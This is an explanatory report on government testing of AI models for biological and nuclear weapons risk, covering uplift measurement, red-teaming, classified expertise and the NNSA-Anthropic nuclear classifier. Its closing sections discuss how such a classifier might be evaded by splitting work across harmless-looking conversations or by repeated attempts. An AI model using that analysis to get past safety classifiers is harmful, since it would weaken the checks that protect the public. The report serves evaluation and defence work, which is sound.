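# Access to classified weapons expertise and government testing of AI biological risk

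## How governments test whether AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Large AI models can explain biology, help design experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. This helps scientists, but it might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Several governments therefore test the most capable models for this danger, often before release. Most of the tests rely on published science. Governments also hold secret knowledge about biological weapons, but those that test AI have very unequal access to it. How much this matters depends on what a test involves and which parts of it secret knowledge could improve.

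In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is responsible for the testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the office recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the national security community, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU AI Act.

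### Uplift and the comparison group

The central measure in this field is uplift, or how much more likely a person or group is to complete a harmful task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. The success rate with AI means little without this comparison. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help. If 28 out of 100 similar novices complete it with a search engine, the chatbot added almost nothing. If only 3 do, the chatbot made success ten times as likely.

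Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means AI gives no help, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. However, the ratio doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, though a government would respond to the two very differently.

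The comparison group must also have internet access, because a real attacker would. Without it, the test would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a benchmark, which is a set of questions for the model to answer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), a public draft of voluntary guidelines, says benchmarks usually contain hundreds if not thousands of questions. Testers can run a benchmark on every new model and compare the scores. But a benchmark measures only whether the model can answer the questions, not whether a person could use the answers in a laboratory. The draft suggests starting with cheap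 tests, because a low enough score can clear a model, and moving to more expensive ones if the result is unclear or worrying. Easy questions are no longer much use for this, because leading models already matched human experts on many of them when the draft appeared.

In red-teaming, experts question a model to try to get harmful help from it, following up on whatever looks promising. This can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but it usually lacks a baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could have found by searching the web.

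Controlled trials on written tasks compare how people perform with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants without a science background worked through difficult biology questions. They alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only ordinary sources such as web search, so each person served as their own comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Amazon, in which non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios, some with a model and some with only the internet. Graders had to judge whether the plans would have worked, because nobody carried them out.

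Wet-lab studies have people do physical laboratory work with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. They can capture tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully learn from written instructions. They are also slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study with four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. It compared a group that had AI and the internet with a group that had only the internet. The internet-only group used laptops and phones supplied by the study, with firewalls that blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Its members could read discussion forums but not post on them, so that no outsider could coach them.

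These studies also need many participants to detect rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable starting point for detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even then, if each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success, and it takes about 300 people to reach 95%. A small study in which everyone fails is therefore weak evidence that no one would ever succeed.

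### Why the model may have to go to the secrets

Classified information is information that a government has officially marked secret. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and other governments have similar levels. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision, after vetting, that they may see material up to a stated level. They must also have a "need to know", meaning a reason connected to their job, so a cleared nuclear engineer cannot read biological files out of curiosity. They must read the material in a secure facility, which is a room, network or computing system that the government has approved for the purpose.

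Classification rules complicate the testing of commercial AI models. A question that contains a classified fact is itself classified, and typing it into an ordinary chatbot would send it to a company whose servers and staff are not approved to hold it. An official who tells the developer that an answer was correct may also be confirming a secret. Testers therefore have to bring the model into an approved system before they ask it anything classified.

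The US government has already tested an AI model for nuclear weapons risk in a classified setting. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes tests of a Claude model by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and their laboratories. Anthropic, which develops Claude, believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. For the developer to use the results, its staff must be allowed to receive them. Anthropic says that after a year of such testing, NNSA gave it a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations, written at a classification level its team could receive. This arrangement may not carry over easily to biological weapons, because nuclear secrets have their own legal category and biological secrets don't.

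A lot of material is sensitive but not classified. *Latest from the FMF*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. The prompts were awaiting an information hazard review to check whether publishing them would help an attacker. Holding back such prompts takes discretion and decent computer security, but not a security clearance.

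### From threat model to report

A test starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, for what purpose, with what resources and by what steps. Secret knowledge could help a good deal with this, because intelligence agencies may know who has shown an interest in biological weapons and what those people could actually do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft says government agencies have unique access to information on threat actors and past incidents. Testers can start without it, though. The same draft describes three attackers in general terms: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also notes that the historical record of chemical and biological attacks is thin. Secret files may add to that record, but only to the extent that more attacks have taken place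 than are publicly known or that known attacks can be described in more detail.

Next the testers choose tasks. They cannot have volunteers make a weapon, so they pick a safer task that requires similar skills, or test individual parts of the work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends checking with both scientific and national security experts that performance on the substitute task is informative about performance on the real one. Classified knowledge could change which tasks the testers choose. People who have seen the files of an old weapons programme might know that a task which looks routine in the journals caused years of difficulty, or that a feared obstacle was easy to get round. Testers without that knowledge rely on the open literature and working scientists, and may leave something out without knowing it.

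Testers then write an answer key. For most questions, they can rely on published papers and the experience of laboratory scientists. Classified records could supply answers that the literature lacks or gets wrong. Testers sometimes also keep a key private because a model may have memorised the answers to published questions during training, but ordinary confidentiality is enough to prevent this. A wet-lab study hardly needs a key, because a physical measurement shows whether the procedure worked.

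Running the model mostly takes AI skill. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, and sometimes train it further to find out how much it can do, rather than just what it does by default. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its taxonomy of biological tests that developers run many of them before adding safeguards. This matters because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might later unlock. The developer's cooperation helps a lot at this stage, while secrets about weapons add almost nothing. A secure facility can even hinder testing if its computers cannot run the newest model with the tools an ordinary user would have.

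Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical experts and two experts in terrorist or criminal operations score each plan, without telling them whether its writer had used AI. Another expert joined if two scores differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale. This guards against bias and careless marking, but less against ignorance that all the graders share. If they all learned the subject from the same open literature, they could all approve a plan that a cleared specialist would know to be unworkable, or dismiss one that would succeed.

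Experts also disagree about how to interpret the scores, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that a difference would count only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when a study makes many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks, because in this field missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. They would prefer studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. The same data could pass one standard and fail the other. Secret knowledge might still help in setting thresholds. Gupta and colleagues derived one threshold from how often known historical attempts had succeeded,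 and a government may know of plots that never became public.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, which needs enough detail to fix whatever they found. If the finding is classified and the company's engineers have no clearance, the testers may be able to say little more than that a problem exists, unless someone writes a version the engineers are allowed to read. For sensitive details that aren't classified, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), suggests that the developer leave them out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement alongside the results. The public sees much less than the developer does. The AI Security Institute leaves its work on dual-use science (science with both beneficial and harmful uses) out of its published agenda, and ABC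 News reported in November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its research.

### What an untested step does to the result

The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft observes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which AI makes easier. A test may miss one of these tasks. In the author's illustration, which uses invented numbers, an attack needs four steps and fails if any one fails. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at another, the chance of the whole attack is the product of the four chances. The testers have examined three steps and know nothing about the fourth.

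| | Without AI | With AI, untested step unchanged | With AI, untested step also improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three tested steps | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Untested step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Whole attack | 0.0125 | 0.0512 | 0.1536 |
| Compared with no AI | 1 | about 4 times | about 12 times |

An untested step distorts the measured uplift only if AI changes the chance of success at that step. In the middle column, the untested step multiplies both totals by 0.1, which cancels out of the ratio, so the testers measure the uplift correctly. In the last column, AI triples the chance of success at the untested step, but the testers still report a factor of 4, which is too low by a factor of 3.

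The testers' error is limited because no chance can exceed 1. If the chance of completing the untested step without AI is 0.1, AI could multiply it by at most 10, which would raise total uplift from about 4.1 to about 41. If the chance is 0.9, AI could raise total uplift only to about 4.6. Someone with secret records of how hard the step has proved in practice could therefore estimate how much leaving it out of the tests might matter, without testing the model on it. They could also help estimate the absolute chance of an attack, which depends on the difficulty of the untested step whether or not AI changes it.

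The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a person who is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at others. In an extreme case, half of all would-be attackers succeed at all three tested steps and the other half fail at all three. Each step then has an average success rate of 0.5, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.125, but the true chance of completing all three steps is 0.5. Attackers can also try again. A step with a 0.1 chance of success per attempt has about a 0.41 chance over five independent attempts, so a model that only saved time could raise the odds by allowing more attempts. An attacker may also find a route that avoids the hardest step. A model that helped find that route would raise the overall chance of success without making anyone better at the steps the testers had measured.

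## What is secret about biological weapons, and who holds it

Secret records can improve a test only if they exist and the testers can reach someone who understands them. This is fairly simple in principle for nuclear weapons, because US law puts information about them in its own category, and the laboratories that hold it still employ people who design and maintain warheads. For biological weapons, by contrast, most of the relevant science appears in ordinary journals, and the secret part is scattered across old archives, intelligence files and defence laboratories.

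### Nuclear secrets and open biology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts US nuclear weapons information in a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born classified", which means it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision. According to an article in a CIA journal, this applies even to information that private researchers develop without federal help. On that reading, an AI model that worked out part of a bomb design from public physics could produce Restricted Data even if it had never been given classified information.

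The secrecy also has no end date. Under the Department of Energy's *Generation and Review of Documents Containing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, a document stays classified until an authorised person declassifies it.

Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, do most of the US design work on nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of scientists and security experts, describes the people with the special clearance for this work as, in effect, a closed society. Nuclear secrecy is also reinforced by a physical barrier, because someone who understands how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is much harder to get than the principles.

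Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Officials can classify biological information only under the general rules in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set four conditions:

- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed categories. Section 1.4(h) is "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction".
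- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.

The condition about ownership and control excludes most of biology. As the National Academies committee explained, in effect only work done in government laboratories or under government contract can be classified. If a university biologist publishes an alarming result from privately funded work, the government generally has no power to classify it. Patents are an exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government had no part in the invention. An AI company does not hold classified information merely because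 its model gives a dangerous answer drawn from published papers.

US policy favours openness even for research that the government funds. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet bloc was using American science to strengthen its armed forces, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. The directive therefore leaves fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that believes a project it funds needs secrecy must formally classify it. Agencies must consider whether classification is needed before awarding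 money, and review their grants periodically afterwards. They cannot impose looser restrictions instead unless a statute allows it.

This policy came under pressure after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2002 the Defense Department circulated a draft regulation that would have extended its controls to basic research, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003). The department withdrew the draft after researchers objected. It reaffirmed NSDD-189 in a memorandum to the armed services, *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008).

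Secrecy would also have been hard to enforce. In the early 2000s the American Society for Microbiology alone published about 6,000 papers a year. It received 13,929 manuscripts in 2002, screened 313 of them for security concerns because they dealt with listed dangerous agents, and sent two to its full publication board. The National Academies committee concluded that mandatory controls on information in the life sciences would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security". It also noted that major universities had banned classified research on campus, so secrecy would have deprived the government of help from many of the best young biologists.

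The US government later divided AI testing along similar lines. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned the Commerce Department to lead unclassified testing for biological risk and the Energy Department to lead on nuclear risk.

Published information about biology can become secret when someone compiles it. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection itself meets the standard for classification. For example, government specialists might write 100 test questions for an AI model, all drawn from published papers. Each question could be harmless, but the selection could show which problems the specialists consider decisive, so they might have to classify the set.

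### What remains secret

Secrets about biological weapons fall into four broad categories. Outsiders can identify the categories from the law and official statements, but they cannot tell how much useful material each one contains.

| Category | What it may contain | Who mostly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of old offensive programmes | Results of weapons research and trials, including failures | Defence archives and national archives |
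| Intelligence on foreign programmes and groups | Who has sought weapons, and with what people and facilities | Intelligence agencies and defence ministries |
| Threat characterisation | Government experiments and analysis on what a possible weapon could do | Biodefence laboratories and security agencies |
| Gaps in defences | Weaknesses in detection, medical supplies and emergency plans | Health, defence and security agencies |

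According to the National Academies committee, every major combatant in the Second World War had some kind of biological weapons programme. The American one began in 1942, employed 3,900 people at its wartime peak and coordinated its work with Britain and Canada. After the war, US officials gave the head of Japan's programme immunity from prosecution in exchange for his research data, which is still in the US National Archives. The Soviet programme became the largest, with more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s.

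Some American records have long been public. The National Security Archive (2001), a private research group, published declassified papers on the decision to end the programme and later added the Army's official history. In January 2002 the New York Times reported that the government was selling hundreds of declassified documents that amounted to "cookbooks" for biological weapons. The Independent reported that scientists and military experts were lobbying the White House to make such papers secret again.

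In *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction*, issued two months later, White House chief of staff Andrew Card (2002) ordered every department to review its holdings. The attached guidance told agencies to keep weapons information classified whatever its age, and to reclassify anything that had been declassified but that the government had never released to the public. The administration separately began to withdraw more than 6,000 documents, mostly on making chemical and biological weapons, according to a New York Times report summarised in Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*. Withdrawal does not retrieve copies that people already have, so some officially secret information may still be in private hands.

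Less should also remain secret because the records are old. Under the 2009 order, agencies can exempt weapons information from the automatic release of records at 25 years. At 50 years, the standing exemption covers only "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction and material that would expose human sources. Agencies can keep other information secret only in extraordinary cases. The last records of the American offensive programme turned 50 around 2020. If agencies have kept to the timetable, what they still withhold should be a small part of the original record, though probably the most sensitive part.

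Intelligence on other countries is more current and the hardest to replace with open sources. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept a major secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them. An outsider who relied on Soviet publications and official statements could have missed it. But intelligence can be wrong. American and British concerns about Iraq's reported weapons programmes, including biological ones, were a main reason for the 2003 invasion, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. A test based on a secret assessment repeats any mistakes in it, and fewer people can notice them.

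Governments also attach conditions to the intelligence they share with each other. Under the 2009 order, unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information is presumed to harm US national security. An American tester who learns something from a British file may therefore need Britain's agreement before passing it to a third country or an AI company.

Threat characterisation means studying, in the laboratory or on paper, what a possible weapon could do. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, has produced a series of bioterrorism risk assessments, which compare possible attacks so that officials can decide what to prepare for. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, objected to an early one because it did not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats. Unpublished experimental results would be more useful for AI testing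 than these assessments.

Knowledge of gaps in defences is less useful for testing whether a chatbot makes a weapon easier to produce. It helps a government estimate how much damage an attack would do and how soon anyone would notice. It is more useful if the testers also want to know whether a model can help an attacker avoid detection.

### The people who have the knowledge

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and confined American work to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but allows research for protection and other peaceful purposes.

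As a result, no Western government has a biological counterpart to Los Alamos, where older designers train younger ones to work on real weapons. Someone who joined the American programme at 25 in its final year would be about 82 in 2026. The Soviet programme lasted until at least 1992, so many of its former staff are younger. A few of them left and described their work to Western officials. They include Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992. The National Academies committee noted that few American biologists knew about their country's past programme, whereas physicists had worked on government weapons more or less continuously since the Second World War.

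When officials speak of biological weapons experts today, they mostly mean defence researchers, intelligence analysts and former inspectors. The researchers study dangerous organisms to detect them or protect people from them. The analysts know about foreign programmes but may never have worked in a laboratory. The inspectors have seen other countries' facilities and questioned the staff.

The main US centre for biodefence research is Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the home of the offensive programme. It houses the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, and the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre there for threat characterisation and forensic work. The National Academies committee said Fort Detrick had been relatively open since 1970 and that even the research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, was unclassified. A biodefence scientist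 may therefore have worked with dangerous organisms for years and seen very few secrets. The nuclear weapons laboratories also do biodefence research, so the Energy Department has some biologists who already work within its security system.

Much of Britain's expertise is at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where Dstl now does defensive work on the site of the old offensive programme. Because the wartime allies coordinated their research, British and American files may contain each other's results.

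The European Union has no defence laboratory on this model, but its member states have their own. In France, the defence procurement agency runs a centre south of Paris for protection against CBRN weapons. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO does similar work for the defence ministry. Sweden's Defence Research Agency, FOI, has its specialists in Umeå. Each works under national secrecy rules, so a French clearance does not give an official in Brussels access to a Swedish file. Europe has the expertise, but the AI Office may not be able to draw on these laboratories.

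Countries in the Convention agree to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes and facilities, so the existence and general purpose of these laboratories are mostly public. The public does not know which classified records each laboratory holds or how many of its staff have read them.

### When defensive work resembles weapons work

To find out what an attacker could do, defence researchers may have to do some of it themselves. The National Academies committee found no "bright line" in biology between purely defensive and purely offensive knowledge or facilities.

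On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that the United States had been running secret projects that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The projects began under President Clinton. In one, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb. In another, the Pentagon commissioned a small production plant made from commercially available equipment and ran it with harmless organisms. The Pentagon also drew up plans to reproduce a modified organism that Russian scientists had described. Officials said the projects were meant to help them understand the threat, although some told the reporters that the work tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

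The government defended the research the same day. RFE/RL (2001) reported that White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called it purely defensive and fully in accord with international agreements. At the Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said all of the work was consistent with treaty obligations. Neither statement gave outsiders a way to check. A model bomb looks much the same whether its builders want to defend against it or use it, and the government had kept secret the details that might have shown which they intended.

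Some European officials were uneasy, and one complained that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The timing made this worse, because the United States had just rejected a negotiated agreement on enforcing the Convention.

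Jonathan Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* in 2004 that federal spending on civilian biodefence had risen more than 18-fold since the 2001 attacks, from $414 million to a requested $7.6 billion. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that threat assessment projects could make attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately spreading disease. That effect is hard to measure, and a government that refused to do such studies might misjudge the threat and spend its money on the wrong defences.

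Classified AI testing can raise the same suspicion. Cleared specialists who write realistic tasks and record which answers would work produce material that could help a weapons programme. A foreign government that learned of this work would have to take its defensive purpose on trust. US officials later planned a safeguard against this kind of misunderstanding. The risk of misunderstanding is also a reason to use harmless substitute tasks where they would be equally informative.

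### How far documents carry a programme

A testing team with access to the complete records of an old weapons programme might learn less from them than their secrecy suggests. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars who have studied past programmes and interviewed people who worked in them, argue that much of the knowledge that made the programmes work was tacit. Staff at a new site could struggle to repeat a result from written instructions until someone who had done it before came to help. Management mattered too, because strict secrecy kept specialists from comparing notes and could slow a programme down.

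Steven Aftergood made a similar point in Secrecy News' *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002). He thought "cookbook" was a misleading name for the American documents, because a cookbook lets a beginner bake some sort of cake, while a technical report cannot readily capture the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

Two cases suggest that skill matters, though they cannot separate its effect from that of access to materials, good management or luck. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that an experienced researcher at Fort Detrick had sent them. He died before any trial, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came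 from.

Officials ended the American programme partly because they worried that the United States was pioneering an "easily duplicated technology" that other countries would copy. The Soviet Union later surpassed the American programme, but it needed tens of thousands of people to do so. Technology that is easy for a large state to duplicate may be out of reach for a small group. Gerald Epstein, an analyst at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency whom Secrecy News quoted, drew this distinction in 2001. He expected a sophisticated adversary with enough time and resources to succeed, but thought it was still worthwhile to make the work harder because not every attacker would be "sophisticated, patient, or rich".

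The age of the evidence is a bigger problem for the tacit knowledge argument. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew mainly on programmes whose staff had no AI models, cheap DNA synthesis or automated laboratories. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that such advances are giving new actors capabilities once limited to state programmes. If a model can suggest why an experiment failed, it may replace some of the help that a novice used to need from an experienced colleague. An old file could then overstate how difficult a step is today. The wet-lab studies are a better guide to current difficulty than any archive, because they measure what people can do with current tools.

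The files can still be useful to testers, who have an easier job than a weapons maker. A report too incomplete to build anything from may contain enough to show that a model's confident answer is wrong. Records of failure are especially useful because scientists tend to publish what worked. But someone with no laboratory experience may not be able to tell whether an old experiment failed because the idea was bad, the equipment was poor or the staff were inexperienced.

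An experienced person who has not seen the file might therefore be more useful to a testing team than the file alone. Many people with relevant skills work in universities, companies and public health laboratories and have never held a clearance. An AI developer or a government without access to weapons secrets can hire them. George Smith, a microbiologist quoted in the same issue of Secrecy News, thought that people with "an exacting knowledge of the hands-on work" might be the best judges of how dangerous the documents were. He called it a misperception that only veterans of classified programmes had this ability.

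An outside team cannot hire all the knowledge it might want. A civilian microbiologist may be expert in growing and handling organisms but know little about the parts of weapons work that have no peaceful use. People who learned about those parts in government service usually remain bound by secrecy agreements after they leave, and may have to submit their writing for official review. A former inspector can help an outside team judge whether a threat model is realistic, but cannot add a classified fact to the answer key. The inspector's experience also doesn't cover what intelligence agencies have learned since.

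## How NNSA tests AI models for nuclear risk

The best documented case of a government testing commercial AI against weapons secrets involves nuclear rather than biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic has since explained much of the method and published accuracy figures for a safeguard it developed with NNSA, so outsiders can learn a good deal about how an agency passes secret judgements to a company. But Anthropic doesn't publish the test results, which leaves outsiders knowing very little about how dangerous NNSA thinks the models are.

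### Testing Claude inside a top secret system

Anthropic's formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024, according to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. Testing started in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 then covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Axios reported. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its existing partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services.

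Because nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, NNSA's specialists could not safely ask the public version of Claude realistic questions. In a top secret environment, they could ask whatever they wanted and compare the answers with what they knew.

NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming the models in this way. The published accounts leave out how many people took part, which tools the models had and whether Anthropic had removed their safeguards. They also don't mention a comparison group working without AI. The tests may have shown what information Claude could produce about nuclear weapons, but nothing public shows that they measured uplift.

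Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information. For example, Anthropic's engineers might learn that a new model did worse than the previous one in some broad category, without seeing the question or the answer that worried the testers. That could be enough for them to decide that the model needs stronger protection, but they could not fix a particular answer without seeing it.

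In the same document, Anthropic reports the scores from its own biological tests, including a trial in which twenty biologists with PhDs worked with or without Claude, and explains what it thinks they mean. Readers can judge that interpretation for themselves, which they can't do for nuclear risk because the document includes no nuclear scores.

### How NNSA passed on a secret judgement

The second stage of the partnership produced a classifier that Anthropic's staff could use directly, which the company announced in August 2025. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories. This one reads conversations with Claude and flags those that seem to concern developing nuclear weapons. It is meant not to flag conversations about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

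To build it, Anthropic needed to know what a dangerous conversation looks like, but the people who knew best could not tell the company everything. NNSA instead shared its list of warning signs, which Anthropic calls risk indicators. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without a security clearance could work with it. Neither organisation released it publicly.

Export controls rely on the same idea. A government can tell manufacturers which machine parts need a licence without explaining how each part could be used in a weapon. A list of things to watch for still reveals some of what the government worries about. NNSA's specialists had to decide which indicators were specific enough to be useful but vague enough to release.

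Anthropic describes the rest of the work as a cycle:

1. NNSA supplied example prompts along with the indicators.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
4. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels and gave feedback, and Anthropic revised the classifier and tried again.

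NNSA could not share classified material with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that a spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for using invented prompts. Anthropic said in its announcement that these limits on sharing between a security agency and a private company were harder to deal with than the technical work.

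The fifth step also passes on secret judgement, so an agency would have to handle it with care. Suppose a company submitted two conversations that differed in only one technical detail, and the agency called one harmless and the other dangerous. The company would then know that the detail mattered. With enough such pairs, it could infer where the secret information begins without being told. Broad prompts and a limited number of rounds reduce this danger, but they also give the company less to learn from.

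Another advantage of the indicators is that they describe conversations rather than a particular model. The first models NNSA tested are now long out of date, so its findings about what Claude 3 Sonnet could do are of little use for judging a model released in 2026. But a sign that someone is working on a weapon should remain a sign whichever model they use.

### What the classifier's scores mean

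In the test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts. The counts in the table below are estimates chosen to fit all of these figures.

| Type of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 12 | 231 |
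| Harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All | 219 | 97 | 316 |

The percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. They also imply that the finding of no false alarms is based on fewer than 100 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of 85. Statisticians would normally treat a perfect score on 85 harmless prompts as compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

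Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A person or another system would have to sort through them.

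The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic ones don't capture. It says the classifier still performed well, but its announcement gives no error rates for real use.

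One of those rates, the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier misses, would be difficult to calculate. Reviewers can count the mistakes among flagged conversations, but they would need some other method to find the dangerous ones that weren't flagged. Anthropic offers one piece of evidence from outside the synthetic test. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, though someone hiding their intent would probably be harder to catch than a tester trying to sound dangerous.

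The test also has the limitation of measuring agreement with NNSA. The agency's indicators shaped the classifier, its examples shaped the test prompts, and its staff checked the labels. If the specialists overlooked a route to a weapon, it could be missing from both the indicators and the test without lowering the score. An attacker might also spread the work over many short conversations, each resembling coursework. The published description does not show whether the synthetic prompts covered this tactic.

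How much the classifier reduces risk depends on how much of Claude's traffic it scans and what happens after an alarm. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using it to monitor "a percentage of Claude traffic", which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described as limited. If the share were 10%, the classifier would catch at most about 9.5% of dangerous conversations. If each attempt has an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 66% chance of getting through at least once, but would set off an average of 19 alarms. A classifier like this is much better at flagging a persistent user than at stopping every dangerous answer.

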